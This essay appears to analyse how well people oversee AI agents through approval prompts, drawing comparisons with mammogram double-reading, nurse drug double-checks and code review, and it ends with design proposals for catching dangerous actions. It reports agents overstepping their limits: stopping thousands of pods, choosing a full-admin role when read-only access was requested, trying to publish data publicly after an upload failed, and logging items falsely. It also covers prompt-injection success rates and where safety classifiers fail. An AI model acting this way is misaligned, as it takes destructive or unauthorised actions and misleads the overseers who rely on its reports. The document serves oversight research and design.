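
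Despite these results, Anthropic advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers depend on. The engineering post from March similarly describes auto mode as an improvement for people who had turned off the prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action.

The advice fits the experiment only if people examine production changes more carefully than the testers examined ordinary prompts. Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough, since testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Users can stay in auto mode and write rules that require their approval for chosen commands, such as those that publish code. They would then see few prompts, each about something they had marked as important. Anthropic has not reported how many dangerous commands people catch with this setup.

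## Second checks of plans, drug doses and computer code

Checking an AI agent's plan, a nurse's drug dose or a colleague's code is more like answering an approval prompt than reading a mammogram is, because the checker judges something before it takes effect. The checker also usually sees the first person's or the agent's answer before starting. When the Dutch screening programme hid the first reader's answer, second readers caught more cancers. Few studies of plans, doses or code compare checking with and without the first answer, but they do show how people check when they can see it.

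### Editing an agent's plan before it runs

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju asked 248 people to complete six everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5, an older language model. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then turned each step into one action in a simulated environment. About half the participants could edit the plan before it ran. Half of those who could edit the plan, and half of those who couldn't, could approve or correct every action. The rest had to accept whatever the agent did.

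The researchers chose three tasks where the agent's plan was correct and three where it was flawed. Before each plan ran, participants said whether they trusted it to produce a correct result. The trust figures in the table come from the 127 participants who could not edit the plan.

| Task | Agent's plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result without editing | Correct result with editing allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
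| Exchange currency | Flawed | 84% | 0% | 12% |
| Repay a credit card | Flawed | 84% | 75% | 70% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 94% | 43% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 92% | 79% |
| Book flights | Correct | 86% | 94% | 91% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 15% | 12% |

Participants distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the correct ones, so their trust did not indicate whether a plan was sound. According to He and colleagues, the clear, logical layout may have made the flawed plans look plausible. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

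The flawed credit card plan still produced the right result three times out of four, so trusting it was not always a mistake. The currency plan is a better test because it always failed unless someone changed it. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both in one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped one. A tutorial had explained this rule, and the editing screen had a button for splitting a step. Even so, only about 14 of the 121 people who could edit the plan got a correct result.

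Editing also damaged good plans. The share of people whose alarms were right fell from 92% to 79% when they could edit the plan. This drop and the improvement in the currency task were the only statistically significant changes. A screening reader who objects wrongly causes a false positive, which further tests can clear up, but a person who wrongly deletes a step from a plan adds a new error, and in this experiment nobody checked the edits.

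A correct plan did not guarantee a correct result either. For the trip to Japan, the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request, which nobody could have seen in the plan. Among people who could not edit the plan, those who approved each action got the trip right 23% of the time, compared with 6% for those who let the agent run. Approving each action therefore caught some of these errors, but most people still accepted the wrong itinerary.

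In the experiment, 104 of the 121 people who could edit the agent's plans changed at least one, yet the flawed plans were hardly better afterwards. This adds to the doubt about whether Claude Code users, who reject 39% of plans, are finding the faults. All participants saw the agent's plan before thinking of their own, so the experiment did not test whether sketching a plan first would have helped.

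### Questions about a plan's assumptions

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether making people answer questions about a plan helps them find its errors. In the experiment, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. For three of the tasks, the researchers had planted an error in the plan, such as a missing step, and carried it over into the draft.

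Participants first rated how ready the work was. One group then had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan, and another had to consider what would happen if the most important step changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and gave written feedback.

People who had to identify assumptions accepted fewer of the flawed plans than people who answered the "what if" question. But they did not differ significantly from people who answered no questions, which is the relevant comparison for deciding whether to ask questions at all.

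The result reversed in a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, where identifying assumptions lowered the odds of accurate feedback by 55% compared with answering no questions. The model also reversed the raw finding that people were less accurate on the tasks with errors. Accidentally swapping accurate and inaccurate feedback in the model would explain both reversals, but that is only a guess. Until someone resolves the conflict, the experiment is weak evidence for or against such questions.

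The questions also came after people had read the plan and the draft and given a first rating. The experiment therefore tested whether questions can prompt people to reconsider, which is different from asking them to judge before they see the AI's answer.

### Defects that pass the tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted errors in an agent's finished work. Thirty-six people used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had an error that made the supplied tests fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which passed the tests but broke one of the task's requirements. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

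Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%), about three times the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. But a third of the tasks had a silent defect, so errors were much more common than in Anthropic's experiment. Participants also spent minutes on each task, and their job was to hand over working code. Fix rates also varied widely by defect, from 8% for one task to 75% for another.

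In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the supplied tests, so few simply accepted the code. But they examined a risk specific to the task in only 40 cases, and in 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised what the evidence meant in 30 cases and fixed the defect in 26 of those. They fixed the defect in two other cases without examining a task-specific risk.

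One task shows why general checks failed. The program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants who missed a defect rarely suspected it. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on those tasks and 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but these groups had only seven and six people respectively. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

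After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They did not check more often than before, but they recognised more of the defects. One participant said that learning of a failure had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Practice may account for part of the improvement, because there was no comparison group that did not see the results.

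A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failing tests. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the real difference could be much smaller.

As in the experiments on plans, all participants saw the agent's work first, so this experiment does not test the benefit of blinding. But it suggests that people can still check the work somewhat independently by working out from the requirements what the program should do. One participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the program ignored capital letters, ran that test, and found the defect. Others asked the agent to check its own code, but the agent may have repeated the misunderstanding that caused the error.

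### Following the agent's account of its work

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to make errors easier to find by changing what people see. They ran three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In the last study, a new display listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People found errors faster with it than with the ordinary log of the agent's steps, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were also 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right.

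People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. In the first of the three studies, an agent recorded in its log that it had added three items to a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, although the cart in the browser held only two. Participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) also relied on the agent's apparent progress. They overlooked its first mistake because it kept working and they expected it to correct itself later.

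These experiments may not predict how often people catch errors in their own work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on oversight for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks.

### Nurses who already know the dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before giving them to a patient. In an independent check, the second nurse verifies the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer, much like a blinded second reader. In a "primed" check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by stating the dose and asking for confirmation.

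In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) measured how often each kind happens. Observers on nine wards of a children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. A reviewer who didn't know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses completed the check for most of them, but it was primed for 3,296 doses (92.5%) and independent for only 36 (1.0%). The check was incomplete or missing for the other 231 (6.5%).

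Double-checking had no significant association with errors where the rules required it. The odds of an error were 0.89 times as high with a double check (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Double-checking could still reduce the odds by about a third, so the study does not prove that primed checks are useless. Nurses may also have skipped the check mainly for doses they considered simple, which would make double-checking look less effective than it is.

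Westbrook and colleagues could not tell whether independent checks work better than others, because their study included only 36 of them. The study is consistent with the Dutch finding that a visible first answer weakens the second check, but did not test it. A systematic review, summarised in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces drug errors. Most of the studies it covered had not examined whether the checks were independent.

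For another 1,577 doses, nurses could choose whether to ask for a second check, and they asked for one on 416. Errors were less likely with these voluntary checks (odds 0.71 times as high, margin of error 0.54 to 0.95), and the errors that occurred were potentially less serious. Nurses may have taken a check more seriously when they had asked for it. But they may also have asked mainly when they had time, and nurses who are not in a hurry probably make fewer mistakes.

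Westbrook and colleagues found that each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 with a single check. At those rates, nurses would have to double-check about 1,160 doses to prevent one error, which would take about 124 hours at 6.4 minutes each. Second readings in England have a similar yield, but each takes only about a minute.

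### Why nurses seldom check independently

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, describes how primed checks develop. Two registered nurses had to sign for each medicine, but there wasn't enough staff or time to repeat the whole process, so the second nurse confirmed what the first had done. The researchers call this "performative at best". Some nurses also thought a familiar drug didn't need a second check, and one said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

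That reasoning is usually correct, so it is hard to argue against on any particular day. A user who has approved the same kind of command many times has a similar reason to approve it again. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of research on the practice, lists low perceived risk among the barriers to proper checks, along with interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse.

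Staff who have a checking procedure may still carry out little of it. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff prepared and gave an opioid drug in a simulation with planted errors. The patient's recorded allergy was noticed by 55% of them, and the mismatch between the name on the wristband and the patient's record by 60%. The double check had seven items, and the median participant completed one. The most commonly completed item was checking the dose, which 48% did. Hiding the first nurse's answer from the second would not help with items that the second nurse doesn't check.

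### A colleague's comment on the code

Most code review tools show programmers the comments that earlier reviewers left. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested whether such a comment changes which bugs the next reviewer finds. Eighty-five developers each reviewed one of two short pieces of code. Each piece had three planted bugs, two of one type and one of another. Some developers, chosen at random, saw a comment that pointed out one of the two matching bugs.

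| Bug named in the comment | Bug left to find | Found by reviewers with the comment | Found by reviewers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash when an input value is missing | Same type | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Crash when an input value is missing | Other type | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Wrong result in an unusual case | Same type | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Wrong result in an unusual case | Other type | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

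Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. Reviewers rarely look for missing input values because they assume another part of the program has already checked for them. Those who saw a comment about one such bug found the second bug about five times as often as those who did not. A comment about an unusual case made no significant difference, probably because reviewers already look for errors of that kind.

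Spadini and colleagues expected the comments to distract reviewers from the other type of bug, but found no significant evidence that they did. They conclude that comments are helpful reminders and that the results give no reason to hide comments from reviewers. But the experiment was too small to rule out distraction. Across both pieces of code, reviewers found the other type of bug 63% of the time with a comment and 71% without. The margin of error for that difference runs from about 28 percentage points lower with a comment to about 11 higher.

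The experiment limits the case for blinding. An earlier opinion can improve the next person's check if it draws attention to a kind of error they would not otherwise consider. But Spadini and colleagues tested only correct comments, and they did not report how often reviewers objected to correct code. In the Dutch screening programme, many of the technologists' warnings were false, and showing them to radiologists led to unnecessary recalls.

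The comments also pointed out problems, whereas an approval prompt shows that an action has been cleared. In a closer comparison, some reviewers would see that a colleague had already approved the code. Spadini and colleagues cite a study by Thongtanunam and Hassan of two open-source projects where reviewers could see earlier votes. How often reviewers agreed with those votes was associated with how defect-prone the code was, but other factors had stronger associations. Because the study was observational, it cannot show that seeing the votes influenced anyone.

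## How approving an action differs from reading an image

Lessons from screening apply to approval steps only where the two tasks are alike. Radiologists are trained to read images, nobody composed those images to convince them, and screening programmes later identify many of their mistakes. People who approve an agent's commands often have none of these advantages.

### Judging a proposal

The second reader of a mammogram sees the same images as the first and can form an opinion from them alone. A person approving an agent's action sees the proposed action but little of the evidence behind it. The agent may have read twenty files and listed the jobs on a server before proposing to cancel one job, while the approval prompt shows only the cancel command.

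Users can't be fully blinded to an agent's choice, because the agent asks permission only for actions it has already chosen. To judge without knowing that choice, they would have to work out the right command themselves, which is the work they gave the agent.

A designer can still hide the agent's reasons, the output of a classifier that has already checked the action, or another approver's vote. Hiding the vote is most like blinding in radiology, because two people then judge the same prompt separately.

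The evidence for hiding the agent's reasons comes mainly from software. Anthropic's classifier did worse when it also received the agent's messages and the results of its commands. Anthropic suspects that a longer record is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. But people may need some of this information. In studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, seeing an agent's steps gave people useful context but could also make them feel justified in relying on the agent too much.

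Hiding the source of the first judgement may be a mistake. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists gave second readings of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The second readers could see the first reader's marks, which came at random from an AI system or one of five other radiologists. All the marks were identical plain boxes, and the researchers revealed the marks' source in a random half of the cases.

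Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew the source of the first reading and in 13.6% when they did not. They had all received a summary of the AI's typical failures, but they could use it only if they knew they were checking the AI.

### A colleague's clearance and a machine's silence

English second readers overruled first readers' clearances equally often whether or not they could see them, while radiologists in the AI experiments missed more cancers when the AI had marked nothing. These results may not conflict, because only about 1 in 20 of the English second readers' objections to a clearance led to a cancer diagnosis. If seeing the clearance had made them miss half of those cancers and changed nothing else, the rate at which they overruled clearances would have fallen only from 2.33% to about 2.27%, a change too small for the study to detect.

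The cancer counts in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* allow a better test. With blinded reading, screening found 3,355 cancers, and the first readers had flagged 3,066 of them. With informed reading, it found 6,301, and the first readers had flagged 5,717. Screening found the other 289 cancers with blinded reading (0.76 per 1,000 women) and the other 584 with informed reading (0.79 per 1,000 women) because a second reader overruled the first reader's clearance.

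If we include interval cancers, blinded second readers caught about 27% of the cancers that first readers had missed, and informed second readers caught about 29%. A proportional drop as large as the one Taib and colleagues measured, from 71% to 39%, would have cut the blinded readers' 27% to about 15%. The English result therefore seems to hold for cancers as well as for recall decisions, although the evidence still comes mostly from comparing different centres.

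An agent's proposal is probably closer to the absence of a machine mark on an image. People use an agent to save effort, just as a radiologist may use AI marks to decide where to look, while an English second reader's job is to repeat the whole reading. The experiment by Bernstein and colleagues is especially similar in form to approving an agent's action, because radiologists received an explicit verdict before deciding, and wrong "normal" verdicts made them miss more cancers.

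But some of the harm in mammography may have come from readers searching unmarked areas less carefully. A one-line command leaves little to search, so the parallel is stronger for a long script or plan.

Sossavi and colleagues compared human and AI first readers directly, and their results do not suggest that people defer more to a machine. After adjustment for whether the first opinion was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that opinion came from the AI (margin of error 1.5 to 3.2). But most of this advantage came from second readers dismissing the AI's false alarms, some of which were easy to recognise. They dismissed 63% of the AI's marks on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on harmless lumps.

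Approval prompts never show an agent's false alarms, so the figures for missed cancers are more relevant. First readers, human or AI, missed a cancer in 52 readings. Second readers found it in 20 of those readings (38%), although they caught 88% of cancers overall. The formula for two checks gives a correlation of about 0.61 between the first and second readers' misses. Without a blinded group, we cannot tell how much of that correlation came from copying rather than from cancers that were hard for everyone.

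An agent's proposal probably makes people less likely to notice a danger, but the size of the loss in the mammography experiments is a poor guide to how large it would be for commands.

### Why detection held up in one task and fell in the other

English mammogram readers kept their sensitivity over 200 cases, while Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Both groups may have become more reluctant to object. The English readers' recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, which on the bell-curve assumption means their decision threshold rose by about 0.17 standard deviations. The same rise would have lowered the testers' catch rate from 17% to about 13%. A fall to 5% would take a rise of about 0.7, four times as large.

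Part of the testers' decline may have come from differences between the people who reached 50 prompts and those who did not. If the rest is real, several explanations are possible, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Possible explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Mammogram readers are experts | People trained to judge commands would keep their catch rate |
| They control their own pace | Approvers who choose when to answer would keep theirs |
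| Detection is their main task | A dedicated approver would do better than someone interrupted while coding |
| Their programme audits them | Regular results on planted commands would prevent the decline |
| Their decisions affect real patients | Users would decline less on their own projects than paid testers did |

Expertise may help people stay accurate as they speed up during a session. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite evidence that experts can sometimes tell within a quarter of a second whether a medical image contains an abnormality. An experienced programmer may recognise a disk-wiping command almost as quickly, but not if it is hidden inside a script.

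Experience only partly protects against wrong advice. AuntMinnieEurope reports that when radiologists saw an AI's wrong grade first, the least experienced followed it 41.7% of the time and the most experienced 30.0%.

The evidence on pacing is mixed. Airport screeners who controlled their own pace showed a clear decline only when bags arrived quickly. But Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also describe a study of 16 radar operators, with simulated data mixed into live air traffic, that found no decline. Radar operators cannot choose when aircraft appear, so control over pace is not always necessary to prevent a decline.

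Being rushed may make people rely more on a machine. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Time pressure moved their estimates closer to the AI's, but it did not make them abandon correct answers for wrong AI advice more often. An agent that sits idle until someone answers an approval prompt may create similar pressure.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) casts doubt on several explanations. It examined how people reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they left 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period.

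Code reviewers usually choose when to work, treat review as a task in itself, and review real software. If their scrutiny still declined, these conditions are not enough to prevent it. But the agents were updated during the study, so the code they wrote may have deserved more approvals. The study also followed reviewers as they gained experience, rather than over a single session.

Real stakes do not guarantee steady attention either. Of the four studies of real work that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found, one reported a decline among wartime radar operators after 30 to 45 minutes. Another, the Norwegian mammography study, reported a small drop in detected cancers.

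The most plausible explanation is that finding cancer is a mammogram reader's main task, while an approval prompt interrupts work on something else. After 200 cases, English readers still spent an average of 55 seconds on each woman. A tester could approve a command without reading it and carry on coding. Researchers could test this by giving the same commands to two randomly chosen groups, one that only approves commands and one that also writes code.

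The lack of audit probably matters too. In the coding experiment with silent defects, participants found more of the defects after learning how their earlier solutions had performed.

### Finding out which decisions were wrong

Screening programmes confirm cancers with a biopsy and learn about many of their misses from interval cancers, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues could check whether sensitivity fell along with the recall rate. *Habituation at the Gate* found a similar pattern of fewer objections and less effort, but nobody can tell whether the reviewers had become careless without knowing which approved changes were faulty.

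Most approvals have no equivalent follow-up. Nobody learns whether a refused command would have caused harm, because it never runs, and damage from an approved command may appear weeks later, when the user no longer connects it with the approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 73% of the actions taken by its customers' agents have a person involved in some way. But the company could not tell, for example, whether the financial trades that agents ordered had taken place.

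Anthropic reports that its classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions in real work, but this figure has the same problem. It is based on 52 actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. It therefore leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, just as a screening programme that counted only the cancers it had found would leave out interval cancers. If those unnoticed actions are also harder for the classifier to recognise, its real miss rate is higher.

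Even with follow-up on every action, people would still disagree about which ones were dangerous. For *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by risk. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Radiologists disagree too, but a biopsy can usually settle whether a woman has cancer. A log can show that an agent deleted a file, but whether the deletion was wrong depends on what the user wanted.

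Approvers also cannot rely on their own sense of how well they are doing. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants' confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though the share of defects they caught varied widely. The practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study wanted to be able to work out afterwards what an agent had done, which would at least make some mistakes traceable.

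### The costs of refusing and approving

A mistaken recall leads to further tests, and a missed cancer leads to a delay that can be serious. The consequences of these errors are roughly similar from one mammogram to the next, while the consequences of an agent's actions vary enormously.

Anthropic used a model to classify nearly a million agent actions and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. Many irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, are what the user wants, but some would be disastrous. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent tried to stop processes on about 2,000 pods, the units that run software on a computing cluster. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

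The costs determine how suspicious a person should be before refusing. Suppose that refusing a safe action costs c, approving a dangerous one costs L, and the action has probability p of being dangerous. Refusal is the cheaper choice when p·L is greater than (1 − p)·c, or

p > c/(c + L)

If a needless refusal wastes one minute and a bad edit takes five minutes to undo, the user should refuse when the chance of a mistake exceeds 1 in 6. If a wrong deletion would destroy a week's work, or 2,400 minutes, the user should refuse when the chance exceeds about 1 in 2,400. Someone who applies the same threshold to both will either refuse too many harmless edits or approve too many dangerous deletions.

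A refusal also affects what the agent does next, whereas a decision to recall a patient doesn't change how a cancer behaves. The agent usually looks for another way to do the task, and that way can be worse. In a second incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead.

### Persuasive explanations and hostile text

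An agent can give an explanation that makes its proposal sound reasonable, whereas a mammogram can mislead a radiologist but contains no argument for clearing the woman. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews research in which people took fluent wording or citations as signs of accuracy. Experienced developers also treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

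Explanations do not always make errors more convincing. In the experiment that AuntMinnieEurope reports, heatmaps helped radiologists resist wrong AI grades, but the researchers had inserted those errors by hand. By contrast, an agent that has misunderstood a task will usually write its explanation from the same misunderstanding.

Attackers can also influence what an agent proposes by hiding instructions in a web page or file. In the test of hostile content that Anthropic commissioned, no attack succeeded against its models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar automatic reviewer. No person approved the actions in this test, so it doesn't show whether people would have noticed the attacks.

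Approving an AI agent's actions, like airport security but unlike breast screening, can involve an attacker who keeps trying. A catch rate measured on ordinary mistakes may therefore not apply to attacks. If two checks together miss 4% of dangerous actions, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts gets through is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%, if nobody responds to the failed attempts. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better.

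### Which lessons carry over

| Lesson from screening | How well it carries over | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A second check is worth what it catches among the first check's misses | Strongly | The arithmetic applies to any two checks |
| The number of objections does not measure skill | Strongly | Refusals, like recalls, also depend on willingness to object |
| People miss more dangers when dangers are rare | Strongly | Novices and professionals both show this effect |
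| The rule for disagreements affects the value of a second opinion | Strongly | A user who can overrule a classifier can cancel its catches |
| A machine's clearance can make people miss more | Strongly for scripts and plans, weakly for short commands | A short command needs less searching |
| Hiding the first decision can improve the second | Weakly | The approver always knows what the agent chose |
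| Experience helps people resist wrong advice | Weakly | Reviewers approved more agent-written code as they gained experience |
| Long sessions do little harm to detection | Not at all | The only measurement for command approvers shows a steep fall |
| The same threshold can serve every case | Not at all | Some actions are easy to undo and others are irreversible |
| Past catch rates predict future ones | Not at all for attacks | Attackers can look for what the checks miss |

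## Designing an approval step that catches errors

People who see a prompt for every action miss most of the dangerous actions, so the designer first has to decide which prompts to remove. Nobody has tested an approval step with all the features recommended here. Each recommendation rests on evidence about one part of the step, often from another field.

### Which actions reach a person

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 50 are dangerous. A person who answers a prompt for each action and catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did, stops about 7.

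Suppose a classifier checks the actions first and sends only the suspicious ones to the person. With the 89% sensitivity from the same experiment and an assumed false-alarm rate of 2%, it flags about 45 dangerous actions and 199 safe ones. The person reviews 244 actions, and 18% of them are dangerous, compared with 0.5% of the original 10,000.

| Arrangement | Prompts | Dangerous actions stopped, out of 50 |
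|---|---|---|
| Person sees everything, refuses 13.6% of dangerous actions | 10,000 | about 7 |
| Person sees flagged actions, refuses 13.6% of the dangerous ones | 244 | about 6 |
| Person sees flagged actions, refuses half of the dangerous ones | 244 | about 22 |
| Person sees flagged actions, refuses 90% of the dangerous ones | 244 | about 40 |
| Every flag blocks the action, and no person decides | 0 | about 45 |

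Sending people fewer prompts catches more errors only if they read each prompt more carefully. They would have more time to do so. Reading 10,000 prompts at ten seconds each takes nearly 28 hours, while reading the 244 at a minute each takes about four. Dangerous actions would also no longer be rare among the prompts, and people miss fewer targets when targets are common. In Yan's study, where more than a third of the actions were unwanted, participants blocked about 60% of the unwanted ones. But no one has measured how many flagged commands developers refuse.

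The false-alarm rate strongly affects the workload. If sensitivity stayed the same, the person would see about 84 prompts at the 0.4% rate Anthropic measured for the full classifier, more than half of them for dangerous actions. At the first stage's 8.5% rate, they would see about 890, one in 20 of them for a dangerous action.

This arrangement depends heavily on the classifier, because nobody sees the dangerous actions it allows. On the ambiguous tasks that Ji and colleagues designed, the classifier let through 70% of the unsafe actions it checked. At that rate, only 15 of the 50 dangerous actions would reach the person.

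Some actions should therefore go to a person because of their possible consequences, regardless of the classifier's output. Likely candidates include publishing code, deleting shared data and granting access rights. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. If irreversible actions make up 0.8% of the total, as Anthropic estimated for its customers' agents, asking about all of them would add at most 80 prompts to the 244.

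A few actions should be blocked outright rather than sent to a tired person for approval. Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Users who want to send them must leave auto mode or run the command themselves, and organisations can add their own prohibitions. But people who meet such blocks too often may turn the checks off altogether, as many Claude Code users did with ordinary prompts.

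Exemptions from approval also need care, since many of the unsafe actions in the study by Ji and colleagues were unchecked edits to project files. An edit to a file that controls a deployment or lists stored data for deletion should count as a command.

### Using plans to set the limits

Approving a plan is a poor substitute for checking dangerous actions. A plan leaves out most of the commands, and when people in He and colleagues' experiment could edit flawed plans, they hardly improved them.

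At the plan stage, the program should mainly ask the user to confirm which files, accounts and jobs the agent may change and where it may send data. Yang and colleagues found that a single sentence stating the permitted scope can greatly improve the classifier's later checks.

But those researchers already knew which limit each task would test. Real users have to think of the limits in advance, and someone who forgets to say "only my own files" gets no protection from the rule. The program could draft the limits from the plan, naming the actual folders and job owners. Since people tend to leave a default plan unchanged, the draft should omit risky permissions until the user adds them.

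Approving a plan should not count as consent to everything the agent does to carry it out. In some of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier treated the user's approval of one action as permission for a similar one. An action outside the agreed limits should go to a person even if it would help finish the task.

The limits must also apply when an agent passes part of the work to another agent. The second agent receives the first one's instructions as if they came from the user, so everything it does can look authorised. Anthropic's classifier checks the instructions before the handover, when it can still compare them with what the user wrote.

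### What the approver records first

An approval prompt should begin with the facts a person needs to judge the action: the user's request, the exact command and what the command would change. These include the number of files and their owners for a deletion, and the contents for a script. The program should look up these facts instead of relying on the agent's description. Anthropic already does some of this for its classifier, which checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted.

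The person then records a provisional decision and the main effect they expect the action to have. The program shows the agent's reasons and any classifier verdict only after that. The person can change the decision, and the program keeps both versions.

Two findings support this order. In the Dutch screening study, second readers caught more cancers when they could not see the first decision, and Anthropic found that its classifier did worse when it received the agent's messages. The most direct test, an experiment with altered AI grades reported by AuntMinnieEurope, is less encouraging, because radiologists followed nearly as many of the wrong grades when they made their own judgement first.

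Recording a provisional decision may therefore do little to protect people from a persuasive explanation, but it would let a team count how often the agent's reasons turned a refusal into an approval. The team could use planted commands to measure how often that change was a mistake.

The extra step might take 15 seconds per prompt. That would add about an hour for 244 prompts but nearly 42 hours for 10,000, so the step is practical only after most prompts have been removed.

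If people see only flagged actions, they know that the classifier flagged every action they review. Mixing in actions that a fixed rule sends to a person, along with some planted commands, would make the classifier's decision harder to guess. The program could still show people that nearly one prompt in five is dangerous, which would give them a reason to read each prompt without revealing how the classifier had judged it.

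### When two people should decide

A second approver roughly doubles the labour and makes the agent wait longer. Suppose two people each refuse half of the 45 dangerous actions that the classifier flags, and either can stop an action. If their misses are independent, they stop about 33, compared with 22 for one person. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, they stop about 28.

That gain justifies the extra effort when an action is irreversible and affects other people, such as deleting a shared database. The program should give each person the same facts and hide the first vote until the second person has decided. Written instructions to check separately may not be enough, since the nurses Westbrook and colleagues observed almost never checked independently. Hiding the vote doesn't help, though, if the approval prompt leaves out a fact that both people need.

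Double-checking only a convenient category of cases can lose most of the benefit of double-checking them all. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* compares three ways of reading the mammograms of 28,636 women. Double reading for everyone found 148 cancers. Single reading would have found 137, and double reading only for women attending their first screen would have found 138. The comparison rests on only 11 extra cancers, but it suggests using second checks where they change outcomes. For example, a rule that requires two approvals only for new employees' agents could miss dangerous actions by other employees' agents.

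Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera to a database. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026.

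This rule will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Systems already in use by then fall under it only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

Article 14(5) gives each checker a veto, because both must confirm the match. It does not explicitly bar the second person from seeing the first person's answer. An organisation could read "separately" as requiring only two signatures, which would allow the primed checks that nurses usually make. The rule does not require two people to approve a coding agent's commands.

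### Choosing the pair

An organisation with several approvers might try to match them by skill, for example by pairing a cautious person with a permissive one. Gommers, Abbey and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on nearly 3.6 million mammograms from Sweden, England and Norway in *Optimizing the pairs of radiologists that double read screening mammograms*. They divided readers into four types by whether they found many or few cancers and whether they flagged many or few women, then compared six ways of matching the types with random pairing.

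No method of pairing readers differed significantly from random pairing in any of the countries. In the English data, random pairs flagged 69.3 women per 1,000 and found 9.1 cancers. The six other methods flagged between 68.2 and 70.5 women and found between 8.9 and 9.4 cancers. Pairing a programme's two best readers leaves weaker readers to work with each other, so the average barely changes.

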